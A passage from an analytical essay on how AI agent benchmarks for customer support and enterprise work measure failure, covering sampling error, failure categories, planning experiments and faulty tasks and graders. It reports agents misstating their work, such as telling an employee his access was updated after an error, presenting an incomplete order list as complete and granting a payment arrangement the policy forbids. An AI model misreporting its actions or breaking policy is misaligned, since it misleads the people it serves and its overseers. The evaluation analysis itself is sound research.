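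Li and colleagues made twenty attempts at each task, so it's tempting to put 10,140 in the formula instead of 507. This would give a standard error of 0.5 points. But twenty attempts at a quiet-room request reveal very little about how the model would handle an insurance claim. The correct calculation separates the two sources of variation:

variance of the score = ( *τ*² + *σ*²/*N* ) / *M*

Here *τ*² measures how much the model's chance of success varies between tasks, *σ*² is the average variance of single attempts at the same task, and *N* is the number of attempts per task. Adding attempts reduces only the *σ*²/*N* term, while adding tasks reduces the whole expression.

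Li and colleagues report a standard error of 1.91 points for Claude Opus 5. Making 20 attempts at each task instead of one reduced the error only from 2.1 to 1.9 points, and even a thousand attempts per task would leave it at about 1.9. Running four times as many tasks would halve it. Repetition helped more for Kimi-K3, reducing its error from 2.2 to 1.55 points, because more of its variation is between attempts at the same task.

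Repeated attempts are still useful because they are the only way to measure consistency. They also measure precisely how a model does on these particular 507 tasks. And they help to compare two models that have done the same tasks, because an unusually hard selection lowers both scores.

The standard error can also be too small. It is calculated as if the tasks were independent, but ThinkingBox's tasks come from only five companies, each with its own policy and tools. Claude Opus 5's results for the five companies range from 50% to 81%. If we treat the companies as the sample, the standard error of its average is about five percentage points, which is a better guide to how it might do at a sixth company, provided that company resembles the others.

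CoreCraft's scores are less certain because it has fewer tasks. Mehta and colleagues don't say how many tasks the leaderboard used, but the scores suggest about 195. Of the 17 published scores, 15 match a whole number of tasks out of 195. The best score, 30.8%, would be 60 tasks. If the total was 195, each model would have made one attempt per task.

With 195 tasks, the standard error for a score of 30.8% is 3.3 points, so the 95% margin is about 6.5 points either way, or roughly 24% to 37%. With only the original 150 test tasks, the margin would be 7.4 points. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 led GPT-5.2 by 30.8% to 29.7%, a difference of about two tasks, which is almost no evidence about which model was better. If the number of tasks stayed the same, the 80.5% score reached by November has a margin of about 5.6 points, so luck in the selection of tasks can't explain the rise of about 50 points.

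## Which abilities the failed runs point to

Even a precise pass rate doesn't explain why an agent fails. The record of a run shows only a symptom, such as a search that the agent never repeated. Someone has to infer which ability was missing, and the same symptom can have different causes.

GPT-5.2 stopped at ten search results in two CoreCraft tasks. In one, described by Mehta and colleagues, it had to find all the November orders for a product. It set the search limit to ten, received ten orders going back only to November 18, and reported its answer as if the list were complete. In the other, described by Surge AI, it had to work out which motherboard had sold best. This time it wrote that the limit made a total count impossible and advised the employee to ask a colleague for a report.

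GPT-5.2 apparently overlooked the missing orders in the November task. In the motherboard task, it detected that its lists were incomplete but didn't find a way to get the missing orders. A notice that more results existed might therefore have helped in the November task, but it wouldn't have helped in the motherboard task.

### Failed runs in CoreCraft

Surge AI published several such runs, including their tool calls, in February 2026. Later models have passed far more CoreCraft tasks, so they must have overcome many of these failures.

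In the motherboard task, Claude Opus 4.6 also hit the limit, but it repeated the `searchOrders` call with earlier end dates until a search returned fewer than ten orders. The tools therefore allowed a full count, so the task GPT-5.2 failed was possible. But GPT-5.2 might have found the same workaround on another attempt.

In the return task, `getOrderDetails` doesn't give the delivery date. GPT-5.2 called `searchShipments`, which gave the date as November 13. Gemini 3 Flash instead told the customer that the computer had arrived on November 5 and that the return window had closed on November 26, although the customer had until December 4.

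Surge AI believes Gemini hallucinated the date from the shipment number, ship-251105-676. But the order number contains 251102, so the digits in the shipment number may stand for November 5, the day the shop created the shipment. If so, Gemini mistook a shipping date for a delivery date, which is a different weakness from making one up. A developer could address that confusion by adding the delivery date to the order details.

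The help-article search matches only exact strings, which led to a third kind of failure. Claude Opus 4.6 tried six phrases, including "cooling fan not starting" and "troubleshooting cooling", and found nothing, although "cooling" alone would have found a guide to building PCs. GPT-5.2 made nine searches about a customer's monitor, also without success, although "monitor" alone would have found the user guide. Surge AI concludes that the models kept rephrasing their searches at the same level of detail when they should have simplified them. That's mostly right, but one of GPT-5.2's searches was a single word, "EDID", a technical term for the data a monitor sends to a computer, and no article contained it.

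Mehta and colleagues give a different explanation for what seems to be the same monitor failure. They write that GPT-5.2 started by searching for general articles, when it should first have looked up the order to see which monitor the customer owned. According to Surge AI, the agent had already identified the monitor as a ClarityOne but never searched for that name. The two accounts may describe different runs. If they describe the same one, the explanations conflict on whether the model gathered too little information or failed to use what it had.

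Some failures seem to call for opposite remedies. When an employee asked for the price of a PC, Claude Opus 4.6 added up the prices of the parts and never checked whether the shop sold the same configuration ready-made for less. In another task, GPT-5.2 had to recommend products only if a customer didn't yet qualify for the highest loyalty tier. It correctly found that she had spent $12,083, above the required $5,000, but then made 11 more tool calls to find products priced above $0 that would help her qualify. Training both models to be more persistent would help only with Claude's mistake, because Claude stopped exploring too early while GPT-5.2 continued after it had the information it needed.

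Surge AI also chose these runs from a large number. The 17 entries on the February leaderboard failed about 82% of their attempts on average, which probably amounts to more than 2,000 failed runs. Mehta and colleagues call their three examples representative, but they don't report how many runs fit each pattern, so the examples can't show which mistakes are common enough for a developer to fix first.

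### A proposed order of abilities

Ritchie and colleagues went further by defining five levels of ability. Expert evaluators sorted the failed runs from tests in November and December 2025 by what had gone wrong. The best model, GPT-5.2, passed 61% of the 150 tasks, but only 29.7% of the different set used for the February leaderboard.

| Level | Ability | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tool use | Nova 1 Pro had to find customers in the gold loyalty tier and entered "gold" as a customer's ID |
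| 2 | Planning | Nova 1 Pro and Mistral Medium entered a product's name where the tool needed its ID, without first looking up the ID |
| 3 | Adaptability | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Max found nothing under "Vortex Labs" and reported that the shop didn't carry the products |
| 4 | Groundedness, or keeping to the facts at hand | Kimi K2 Turbo searched for orders from August 2024, although its instructions gave the date as September 2025 |
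| 5 | Common sense | A customer mentioned the name on her account so that the agent could find it, and GPT-5 tried to change the name |

Ritchie and colleagues report that weaker models failed mostly at levels 1 and 2, stronger models at levels 4 and 5, and models in between at all levels. They suggest that developers might train abilities in stages, starting with the lower levels, and that a model proficient at levels 3 and 4 may be ready for use under human supervision.

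The published evidence doesn't establish this order. Ritchie and colleagues don't report how many failures any model had at each level, and they leave that analysis to future work. They also say that the abilities overlap and can develop in parallel, and that even the best models sometimes make basic mistakes with tools.

It's also often unclear which level a failure belongs to. In the examples for levels 1 and 2, Nova 1 Pro made nearly the same mistake, entering information it had into a field meant for something else. Ritchie and colleagues count one as poor tool use and the other as poor planning. In another task, GPT-5 searched all of August's orders one day at a time to find customers who play computer games, which Ritchie and colleagues call a lapse of common sense. But a few months later, Claude Opus 4.6 also searched short periods to get around the ten-result limit, and Surge AI praised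 this as creative.

Even the pattern of weak models failing at low levels and strong ones at high levels could come from the way evaluators label runs. Suppose that two models are equally bad at common sense and make such a mistake in 30% of the runs that get far enough to require it. The weak model makes a tool mistake in 60% of its runs and the strong one in 5%, and evaluators label each failed run by its first mistake:

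| | Tool mistake | Common-sense mistake | Share of failures due to common sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 60% of runs | 12% of runs | 17% |
| Strong model | 5% of runs | 28.5% of runs | 85% |

The strong model is no worse at common sense than the weak one, although it seems to have a special problem with it. Ritchie and colleagues note that weaker models rarely got far enough for common sense to be the main obstacle. To test the order of the abilities, researchers would need separate tasks for each one, so they could see whether models that do well at a higher level almost always do well at the lower ones.

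The February results fit the order poorly. The gaps that Mehta and colleagues found in the best models, such as poor searches and overlooked tools, look more like failures of planning and adaptability than of common sense. The February tasks may have demanded more searching, in which case the level at which a model fails depends on the tasks as well as the model. The five abilities are still a useful checklist for reading failed runs.

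### What ThinkingBox counts as a tool failure

Li and colleagues counted failures by category for ThinkingBox-Bench; CoreCraft lacks such counts. They used fixed rules based on the messages, tool calls and tool results to assign each failed run from 14 models to exactly one category.

| Category | What happened in the run | Average share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Tool usage | The agent didn't recover from an error, an unmet precondition or an unsuccessful lookup | 79.9% |
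| Wrong state update | A change went through, but it was the wrong one | 10.3% |
| Incomplete user resolution | The agent tried to act but ended with an incomplete or contradictory reply | 7.0% |
| No state-changing action | The agent found the information it needed but left out a required change | 2.9% |

The "tool usage" category accounts for four-fifths of the failures, but it covers much more than badly formed calls. It includes cases where an agent searches for a customer and finds nothing, attempts a change before meeting a condition for it, or carries on as if a failed action had worked. The cause might be a poor search term, an overlooked rule or inattention to results, so the figure alone doesn't show that models can't use tools.

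An example from Li and colleagues shows that the label can cover several mistakes. Daniel, an employee, has read-only access to an application and needs write access. The agent should remove his existing access, grant the new access, verify it and record the change in a support ticket. Instead, it tries to grant the new access, gets an error and tells Daniel that it has updated his access. It never removes the old access or opens a ticket. Li and colleagues attribute these omissions to the error, but the agent could still have opened a ticket, and skipping the first step may have caused the error.

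The examples for the other three categories have more in common than their labels suggest:

- In the example of no state-changing action, a customer asks for an update on a ticket about a missing package. The agent finds the ticket and describes its status correctly. But the policy requires it to put such a ticket on hold while the carrier investigates, and the agent leaves it open.
- In the example of an incomplete user resolution, a customer's $745 mixer is 15 days late. The agent opens a ticket and marks it as solved, although it should be on hold until the carrier resolves the problem. The agent's last message is the fragment "In the meantime?"
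- In the example of a wrong state update, a customer asks for more time to pay an insurance bill. The agent sees that she has already had two payment arrangements in the past year, the most the policy allows her, and grants a third.

In all three runs, the agent failed to apply a rule about what to do with a case. It made almost the same mistake in the two delivery cases, since both tickets should have been on hold. The mixer run was put in a different category because its last message was unfinished, but the grader marked the ticket's status as wrong. A developer who wanted to fix the cause would probably group these runs together.

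Li and colleagues acknowledge this limit, calling their categories "observable diagnostics rather than unique causal explanations". Anyone who applies their fixed rules to the same logs gets the same counts, whereas readers relying on impressions might not. But a run can contain a counted event that didn't cause its failure.

Failed runs may often contain tool errors that did not cause the failure. In the ticket run, the agent's first search for the customer's tickets returned nothing because it had used her email address instead of her user number. It corrected this on the next try and still failed for an unrelated reason. Li and colleagues classified only the failures, but to find out how much tool trouble matters, we would also need to know how often it occurs in successful runs. If half of those contained an error or an empty search, such an event would be weak evidence about why the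 other runs failed.

The shares are also a poor guide to which models handle tools worst. "Tool usage" accounts for 96.4% of Claude Opus 5's failures but only 62.5% of those of the small model Qwen3.5-9B. But Claude failed far less often, so these failures make up about 32% of its attempts, compared with 59% of Qwen's. Claude's share of failures is so high because it made few mistakes of other kinds. Wrong updates, for example, account for less than 1% of its attempts, compared with about 22% of o3-pro's.

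### Longer tasks and stricter rules

Experiments can give better evidence of why agents fail, because researchers can change one part of a task and see whether the agent does better. Malay and colleagues ran such experiments in EnterpriseOps-Gym. In the basic test, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 37.4% of the tasks, followed by Gemini 3 Flash with 31.9% and GPT-5.2 with 31.8%. The best open-weight model, DeepSeek-V3.2, passed 24.5%, and the smallest model, Qwen3-4B, passed 13.7%.

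Pass rates fell as tasks grew longer. On average, the commercial models passed about 35% of tasks that took an expert four steps and less than 20% of those that took sixteen. The open models' pass rate fell by about 19 points over the same range. Malay and colleagues attribute the decline to errors accumulating rapidly.

Many failures must depend on something other than the number of steps, such as whether the agent understands the request or knows a particular rule. If an agent had the same independent chance of making a fatal mistake at every step, a pass rate of 35% after four steps would fall to 0.35⁴, or 1.5%, after sixteen. The actual rate was more than ten times as high.

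The type of work seems to matter more than the length:

| Area | Average steps in the expert's run | Tasks passed by Claude Opus 4.5 | Policy checks met, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 6.2 | 51.9% | 79.2% |
| Calendar | 7.0 | 43.2% | 76.1% |
| Combined areas | 7.8 | 30.7% | 61.1% |
| File storage | 8.7 | 49.5% | 66.7% |
| IT services | 9.0 | 23.8% | 30.0% |
| Team workspaces | 9.4 | 50.0% | 81.3% |
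| Human resources | 10.5 | 32.1% | 50.4% |
| Customer service | 12.1 | 34.2% | 45.5% |

Claude Opus 4.5 passed twice as many team-workspace tasks as IT-services tasks, though the two kinds are about equally long. Customer-service tasks take the most steps but weren't the hardest. The three areas where models most often broke rules about permissions and procedures are also among the four with the lowest pass rates. The rule-breaking figures for the other five areas come from fewer than twenty samples each, so small differences among those five mean nothing, but the gap between them and IT services is too large to ignore.

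Malay and colleagues added irrelevant tools to test whether agents fail because they choose the wrong ones. To make the added tools as distracting as possible, they had Claude pick the ones that looked most relevant. Claude Sonnet 4.5's pass rate rose by 0.07 percentage points with 5 extra tools, 2.35 with 10 and 0.64 with 15, which amounts to no real change.

This is good evidence that Claude Sonnet 4.5 can pick the right tools from a modest selection, but not that finding tools is easy in general, since no other model was tested and a real IT agent might have to choose among all 93 tools in that area. The agent also always had every tool it needed, so the list of tools can hint at what the task requires. If the list contains a tool for updating personnel cases, the task probably involves updating one.

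### What an expert's plan adds

The main experiment tested planning. For the three areas with the most rules, Malay and colleagues gave agents a written plan for each task and had them carry it out. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote one set of plans, and the experts who had created the tasks wrote another. These are the results for customer service and IT services:

| Model | Customer service: no plan | Claude's plan | Expert's plan | IT services: no plan | Expert's plan |
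|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.7% | 27.4% | 55.7% | 17.6% | 33.3% |
| Kimi K2 | 7.1% | 19.6% | 42.2% | 12.2% | 29.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 3.8% | 16.8% | 37.2% | 5.6% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3-30B | 5.4% | 15.2% | 33.9% | 6.7% | 20.9% |

In all three areas, the expert's plans raised the pass rates of the three weaker models by 14 to 35 percentage points. GPT-5 passed 36.4% of the customer-service tasks, the best result of any model without a plan, but the much smaller Qwen3-4B passed more when given one. Malay and colleagues conclude that planning is the main bottleneck and that even small models can carry out the work once someone else has planned it.

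The experiment shows that these models can make many of the necessary tool calls. If Qwen3-4B were unable to use the tools, no plan would have raised its pass rate from 4% to 37%. But a plan can contain much more than the order of the steps, and the experts had also created the records and knew the correct result.

Three of the failed runs that Malay and colleagues describe show what this could add:

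| Task | What the agent got wrong | What a plan could supply |
|---|---|---|
| Link a new help article to incident INC0000004 | It used another company's incident with the same number | A fact about the records: the number isn't unique |
| Link a help article to a customer's case and assign the case | It didn't change the case's status to "pending" | A reading of the policy: linking an article requires the change |
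| "Wrap up" James Hill's case and add a survey "using the first task" | It turned the first task into a survey and left the case for Hill to finish | The meaning of the request: close the open tasks and then the case |

These agents failed to check a record, apply a rule or understand an instruction. None of them had all the right steps in the wrong order. An expert's plan could correct all three kinds of mistake, and each correction would appear in the experiment's results as a benefit of planning.

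Malay and colleagues could reply that the agents had access to everything they needed, since the policy was in their instructions and their tools could find the records. Deciding what to look up and which rules apply is arguably part of planning, and they describe the missing ability as making plans that take constraints into account. In this broad sense, they're probably right that planning is a major weakness. But then "planning" covers almost everything except making the calls, so the result gives a developer little idea of what to improve. If agents overlook rules, the company could have its software enforce them, for example by changing a case to "pending" automatically, but that wouldn't help an agent that misunderstands "wrap up".

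The results with Claude's plans are also inconclusive. Those plans improved the weaker models' results by 5 to 13 points, much less than the experts' plans did. Malay and colleagues see the difference as evidence that language models are much worse than people at strategic reasoning. But Claude apparently planned from only the request and the policy, while the experts already knew what was in the records. A fairer comparison would let Claude search the records before writing its plan.

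Even with an expert's plan, Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed 44% of the customer-service tasks and 67% of the IT-services tasks. If we attribute the improvement to the plans, they prevented about 47% of failures in customer service but only 19% in IT services. Some of the tasks that still failed may be faulty. But with the same plans, Claude Sonnet 4.5's pass rate was 10 to 20 percentage points higher than Qwen3-4B's in each of the three areas, so models also differ in how well they carry out a plan.

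A better experiment would give some agents only the relevant facts, others only the relevant rules, and others only the order of the steps. *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (Kang, Mikolajczyk and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this, using ThinkingBox-Bench. GPT-5.4 read records of earlier runs and wrote two kinds of guide for agents, one that set out steps in order and one that described the company's records, their possible states and the rules without prescribing an order. GPT-5.4 then used the guides on tasks that hadn't contributed to them.

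The step-by-step guides did better than the descriptive ones by only 1.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 3.1. GPT-5.4 passed 48.9% of the tasks without a guide. The best set of step-by-step guides raised this by 3.8 points, and the best set of descriptive guides raised it by 2.9. Kang and colleagues caution that the two kinds also differed in other ways. For instance, a single step-by-step guide covered a whole company, while each descriptive guide covered one group of tasks.

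These gains are much smaller than the 14 to 35 points from the experts' plans. One likely reason is that the guides contained general advice, while an expert's plan answers many of the questions that a particular task raises. GPT-5.4 is also a much stronger model than Qwen3-4B and may have had less to gain, so the comparison can't prove that the experts' plans worked mainly by supplying facts and interpretations. But it gives little support to the idea that agents mostly need help ordering steps.

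### Requests that an agent should decline

The 30 impossible tasks in EnterpriseOps-Gym test whether an agent recognizes that it shouldn't go ahead. GPT-5.2 at a low reasoning effort had the highest rate of clean refusals, 53.9%, though it passed only 21.9% of tasks overall. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model overall, scored 50.0%. With so few tasks, the standard error is about nine points, so the order of the leading models isn't reliable. No model did well, and the lowest rate was 30.5%.

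An agent can fail such a task by never noticing the obstacle, by noticing it and trying to get around it, or by discovering it only after changing several records. Suppose someone asks an agent to create a shared folder, move some files into it and give access to a colleague whose account turns out to be inactive. An agent that checks the account first can decline without changing anything. One that follows the order of the request will have created the folder and moved the files before it finds the problem. This would be a planning mistake in the narrow sense, because the agent does the right checks too late. The published rates don't separate this failure from the other two.

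The agents' instructions may also contribute. In the sample calendar and email tasks, the instructions describe the environment as safe and fully authorized and tell the agent not to ask for confirmation before it acts, which may make it more inclined to go ahead when it has doubts. The customer-service instructions, by contrast, tell the agent not to act on a request that violates the policy. Separate results for each area would help show how much the wording matters, but Malay and colleagues report only one rate for all impossible tasks.

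### Newer models on the same tasks

In early December 2026, Claude Fable 5 led Artificial Analysis' *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA Benchmark* with 51.1%, just ahead of Gemini 3.7 Flash at 50.4%. This benchmark uses a different harness and number of tasks from the original study, so the rise from that study's 37.4% is only a rough measure of progress.

The areas with the most rules were still the hardest. When Artificial Analysis launched its leaderboard in July, it reported pass rates of 26% in human resources and 28% in IT services, compared with 58% in email. Claude Fable 5 met 79% of the individual checks, up from about 68% for Claude Opus 4.5 in the original study.

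Some newer models also show a weakness that better planning alone might not fix. Grok 4.5 sometimes got stuck calling the same tools repeatedly. It averaged 17.4 turns per task, compared with 6.5 for Claude Fable 5.

Artificial Analysis hasn't published a repeat of the experiments with plans or extra tools, so the evidence that planning is the bottleneck comes only from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three weaker models. An expert's plan might help Claude Fable 5 much less if the model already finds most of the relevant rules and records by itself.

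## Faulty tasks and faulty graders

A run marked as failed can be evidence of a missing ability only if the agent really failed. A grader can accept a wrong run (a false pass) or reject a correct one (a false failure). Sometimes the task itself is faulty, for instance because a tool doesn't work or the expected solution breaks the company's own policy.

### How errors change a score

Let *p* be the share of attempts in which the agent does the job correctly, *a* the share of correct runs that the grader rejects, and *b* the share of wrong runs that it accepts. The published pass rate is then

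*q* = *p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*b*

Suppose a grader makes each error 10% of the time:

| Attempts that are really correct | Correct and accepted | Wrong but accepted | Published pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 27% | 7% | 34% |
| 80% | 72% | 2% | 74% |

The weak agent gains four points and the strong one loses six, so the gap between them shrinks from 50 points to 40.

Faulty tasks also lower the highest possible score. If 10 tasks out of 100 reject every correct run, a perfect agent scores 90%. Those tasks account for about 14% of the failures of an agent that passes 30 tasks, but half the failures of one that passes 80. As an agent improves, its failed runs therefore become less useful for finding its weaknesses, unless someone first removes the faulty tasks.

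A model reached 80.5% on CoreCraft in November, which also means that at most about a fifth of the tasks can be impossible to pass, assuming the grader doesn't accept many wrong runs. Impossible tasks could then explain at most 28% of the best model's failures in February, unless Surge AI repaired or replaced tasks between the two dates.

### Passing by doing nothing

The best-known false passes come from τ-bench. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested an agent that only returned empty responses. It passed 6% of the retail tasks and 38% of the airline tasks, more than the 35% of airline tasks that an agent based on GPT-4o had passed.

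Some customers ask for things the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, so the records should stay as they were. The empty agent passes these tasks because it changes nothing, and it would pass the impossible tasks in EnterpriseOps-Gym for the same reason.

An agent that crashes after the first message passes these tasks, just like one that reads the policy and explains the refusal. But this doesn't mean every airline score is 38 points too high. Most agents try to help, and one that misunderstands the policy may well change the ticket and fail. The GPT-4o agent scored lower than the empty one, so it must have failed some tasks it could have passed by doing nothing.

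Zhu and colleagues treat this as a problem of task validity, which requires that an agent can pass a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test. They distinguish task validity from outcome validity, which requires that the grader marks a task as passed if and only if the agent completed it. Checking the agent's reply would help, because a customer who asks for a forbidden change should at least get an answer.

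### Testing a grader with known runs

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, tested graders on runs whose correctness the researchers already knew, because reading a grader's code doesn't show how often it errs. They were building a system that writes graders automatically and needed to know which existing graders they could trust as a standard.

For each of 146 airline and banking tasks in τ²-Bench, they started from the reference solution and made four kinds of run:

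| Kind of run | How they made it | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | The expected actions | Pass |
| Do-nothing | No actions | Fail |
| Equivalent | The expected actions plus something harmless, such as an extra lookup | Pass |
| Nearly correct | The expected actions with one step missing or one detail slightly off | Fail |

The grader judged every run correctly on 89 tasks. On another 33, it rejected the do-nothing run but accepted at least one nearly correct run. On these 33 tasks, it rejected an average of only 53% of the nearly correct runs, so an agent that skipped a required step had almost an even chance of passing.

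The other 24 tasks were all airline tasks whose reference solutions change nothing in the database. One of them also checks the agent's messages for required information. The do-nothing run got full marks on the remaining 23, nearly half of the 50 airline tasks in τ²-Bench when Barres and colleagues released it.

These counts alone don't give the rate of false passes. If every wrong run were nearly correct in this sense, the 33 weaker graders would pass about 11% of the wrong runs across all 146 tasks (33/146 × 47%). The figure would be lower if agents made larger mistakes, as they often do, because those are easier to catch. But an agent that gives up early would also pass the 23 airline tasks.

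Zhang and colleagues found no task that rejected an equivalent run. This is weak evidence about how often graders fail correct runs, because the equivalent runs differed only by an extra lookup, which is about the smallest difference two correct runs could have. A harder test would be an agent that solves the customer's problem in a way the task's author didn't think of.

### Correct runs that fail

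Anthropic has described a case in which a Claude model found a valid workaround on an airline task and the grader marked it wrong. A grader that accepts only one final state will make this mistake whenever an agent reaches an acceptable outcome that the task's author overlooked.

The agent may also make the expected decision but record it differently. Kang and colleagues note that in ThinkingBox-Bench, a correct decision fails if the agent enters nonstandard values in the record's fields. Suppose an agent should put a ticket on hold until a parcel arrives, and it enters "waiting for carrier" as the reason where the golden state has "carrier delay". The agent has made a real mistake if the company's software sorts tickets by that field, but the task is at fault if neither the policy nor the tools specified the wording.

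A grader can also be wrong because its author misunderstood the rules. In one airline task, a customer with silver status books a basic economy flight and wants to use her full free baggage allowance, which is one bag under the policy. When Zhang and colleagues had the coding agent Claude Code write a grader without access to the policy, the agent assumed that basic economy included no free bags, so its grader rejected a correct booking. The benchmark's official grader accepted the booking, but a human author can make the same kind of mistake.

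The airline tasks in the original τ-bench contain many such mistakes. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, looked for tasks that almost no agent passed, and especially for those on which stronger agents did worse than weaker ones. Two language models then read the failed runs along with the policy and the expected answer, and the researchers checked each task by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks:

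| Kind of fault | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The expected answer breaks the policy | 9 | The agent should cancel a flight that doesn't qualify for cancellation |
| The customer's instructions are ambiguous | 8 | The customer wants to cancel a reservation, but the instructions don't specify which one |
| The database, a tool or the grader has an error | 8 | The tool for upgrading a cabin changes only the price |

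The most damaging faults are those that fail an agent for following the policy and can pass one that breaks it. A ranking based on tasks with these faults could put the less careful agent first.

Removing the 25 faulty tasks from the original 50 raised the average share of tasks that 13 agents passed in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%. On average, the agents passed 10.4 of the original 50 tasks every time and 10 of the remaining 25, so the faulty tasks contributed only 0.4.

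But Kirgis and colleagues used low pass rates to find suspicious tasks, so the tasks they removed naturally had low pass rates. If some of the 25 were merely difficult, removing them raised the score too much. Their manual check reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it, since careful reviewers disagree. A team at Amazon had separately flagged 24 tasks, 20 of which were also on Kirgis and colleagues' list. GPT-5 flagged 35 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, including many that the researchers considered sound.

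### Errors by LLM judges

A language model used as a judge can accept different wordings, which avoids some false failures, but it also introduces new errors. Zhang and colleagues tested the judge in MCP-Atlas, a tool-use benchmark with 500 tasks. This judge compares the agent's answer with a list of factual claims, and CoreCraft's rubrics work in a similar way.

| What the judge read | Correct verdict | Tasks with the wrong verdict |
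|---|---|---|
| The expected claims, word for word | Accept | 25 |
| A correct paraphrase | Accept | 47 |
| Numbers 4% off, within the permitted 5% | Accept | 100 |
| Numbers 6% off | Reject | 40 |

The judge also changed its verdict on 72 tasks when it read exactly the same text twice, although its temperature was zero.

Under strict grading, rare errors on single checks add up. If a rubric has ten items and a judge wrongly rejects each correct item 2% of the time, independently of the others, a perfect response passes with probability 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. With such a judge, a best score of 80.5% would leave almost no room for improvement. CoreCraft's judge may be more accurate, and Mehta and colleagues' rubrics may have fewer items, but developers should still report how often a judge is wrong about a whole task as well as about a single item.

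### How many failures are wrong

Estimating the share of false failures requires judging a sample of failed runs again. Dong, Ma and colleagues did this in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) for agents that operate websites and desktop programs through the screen. That work differs from calling support tools, but the graders have similar weaknesses.

Two language models reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures, and two groups of people independently reviewed 104 of them, including all those on which the models disagreed. In 10.7% of the runs, the grader had rejected a valid result. In another 4.7%, the task was broken. In total, 15.3% of the failure verdicts were wrong, with a 95% interval from 10.4% to 22.0%.

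For example, one agent correctly listed five book recommendations from a forum and still failed. Another had to find the computer's battery level, but the simulated computer had no battery information.

These two kinds of error need different corrections. Suppose an agent scores 40% and its failures contain errors at the same rates. Counting the rejected valid results as passes raises its score by 6.4 points (60% × 10.7%), and excluding the broken tasks then raises it to about 48%. For an agent that scores 80%, the same corrections add only about three points.

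The rates varied a lot between benchmarks. In WebArena, which grades partly by matching the text of answers, the graders rejected valid results in 21.7% of the failures. In WorkArena, where agents work in ServiceNow's software and the grader checks records and fields, Dong and colleagues found no wrong verdict in 24 failures. This is encouraging for graders that check records, because WorkArena is the closest of the five to the customer-support benchmarks. With only 24 cases, though, the true rate could still be above 10%. The faults in τ-bench also show that a grader can compare records correctly and still give a wrong verdict because the expected answer is wrong.

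Dong and colleagues looked only at failures, so they couldn't estimate false passes. A benchmark's score could be roughly right even if many individual verdicts are wrong, because false passes and false failures can cancel out.

### Corrected versions of τ-bench

In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues at Amazon (2025) estimate that faults in τ-bench limited scores to about 70% on the airline tasks and 92% on the retail tasks. They also judged that 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 retail instructions lacked necessary detail. In some retail tasks, for instance, the customer wants to pay with "the credit card" but has several on file. They published a repaired version, τ-Bench Verified.

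A limit of 70% is consistent with about half of the airline tasks being faulty, because many faults leave the result to luck and don't make a pass impossible. If an agent has to guess between two credit cards, it passes half the time. Ten such tasks out of 50 would lower a perfect agent's pass@1 by 10 points, to 90%, but its pass^5 by 19 points, because it would guess correctly five times in a row only 3% of the time. Ambiguous tasks can therefore make agents look much less consistent than they are.

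Researchers at Princeton left the faulty tasks out instead of repairing them. On Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for the 26 remaining airline tasks, the 13 agents score much higher than on Princeton HAL's page for all 50:

| Pass rate | All 50 tasks | 26 tasks without known faults |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | 58.8% | 83.1% |
| Lowest | 21.3% | 32.1% |
| Difference | 37.5 points | 51.0 points |

If an agent passes 83.1% of the 26 sound tasks but at most 58.8% of all 50, it passes at most about a third of the 24 faulty ones. The faults also hid part of the difference between strong and weak agents.

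On March 18, 2026, the benchmark's developers released τ³-Bench. Barres, who led the work on τ²-Bench, lists task fixes contributed by the community among the changes. Future AGI's *tau bench explained* counts more than 75 fixes and notes that the 2024 repository now carries a warning that its tasks are out of date. A "τ-bench score" can therefore refer to any of several sets of tasks, and a rise from an old score to a new one may be partly due to the fixes.

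The do-nothing problem seems to remain after the repairs. In *Veritas*, Zhang and colleagues also audited banking tasks, which the developers added in τ³-Bench, so their findings about the 23 airline tasks probably apply to the repaired version. Programming benchmarks have had similar problems. Developers who screened 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software, discarded 68.3% of them. A year later, researchers found that 26 of the 500 tasks in the resulting "verified" set still accepted wrong solutions.

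### How to show that a task can be done

Most developers, including Banerjee and colleagues, rely on a reference run. For the telecom tasks in τ²-Bench, Barres and colleagues also used a program to check that the problem remains until the last step of the repair, so an agent cannot pass by doing nothing or stopping early.

A passing reference run shows only that the grader accepts the reference solution. That solution may still be wrong, as in the nine τ-bench tasks with forbidden answers, or impossible for an agent to find from the customer's request and the policy alone.

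A pass by another model is better evidence on this last point, because that model has no access to the expected answer. Kimi-K3, for example, passed tasks that Claude Opus 5 never passed. But the grader may have passed the run by mistake, or the model may have been lucky, so someone should read at least one passing run before using it as proof.

*τ^τ-Bench* (2026), which tests the building of support agents, publishes a measured ceiling for each of its tasks. The ceiling is the score of the strongest setup that experts wrote for tasks of that type and difficulty. It is 98.1% for one banking task and 68.4% for another, so a score of 65% would be poor on the first but close to the experts' best on the second. A better setup might still exceed the ceiling.

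The most convincing test of whether a task is possible is to have a person do it. Singh and colleagues did this on a small scale for τ-Emotion-Bench. They reviewed all 580 tasks by hand and found 101 that needed correction before release. A person then used the agent's tools to complete selected tasks that every model had failed in every attempt, which showed that those tasks were possible.

This isn't a human pass rate, because the researchers selected the tasks. The studies by Zhou and colleagues and by Seshadri and colleagues don't provide one either, because their human participants played the customers. In EnterpriseOps-Gym, the annotators who completed the tasks had also written them and knew the answers. A fair comparison would need experienced support staff who had never seen the tasks, with the same tools, policy and strict grader as the agent. If these staff passed 95% of the tasks,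 an agent's 68% would suggest a large gap between them, but if they passed 75%, much of the agent's apparent shortfall would come from the test.

### Why no model passes 70% of the customer-support tasks in CRM-Agent-Bench

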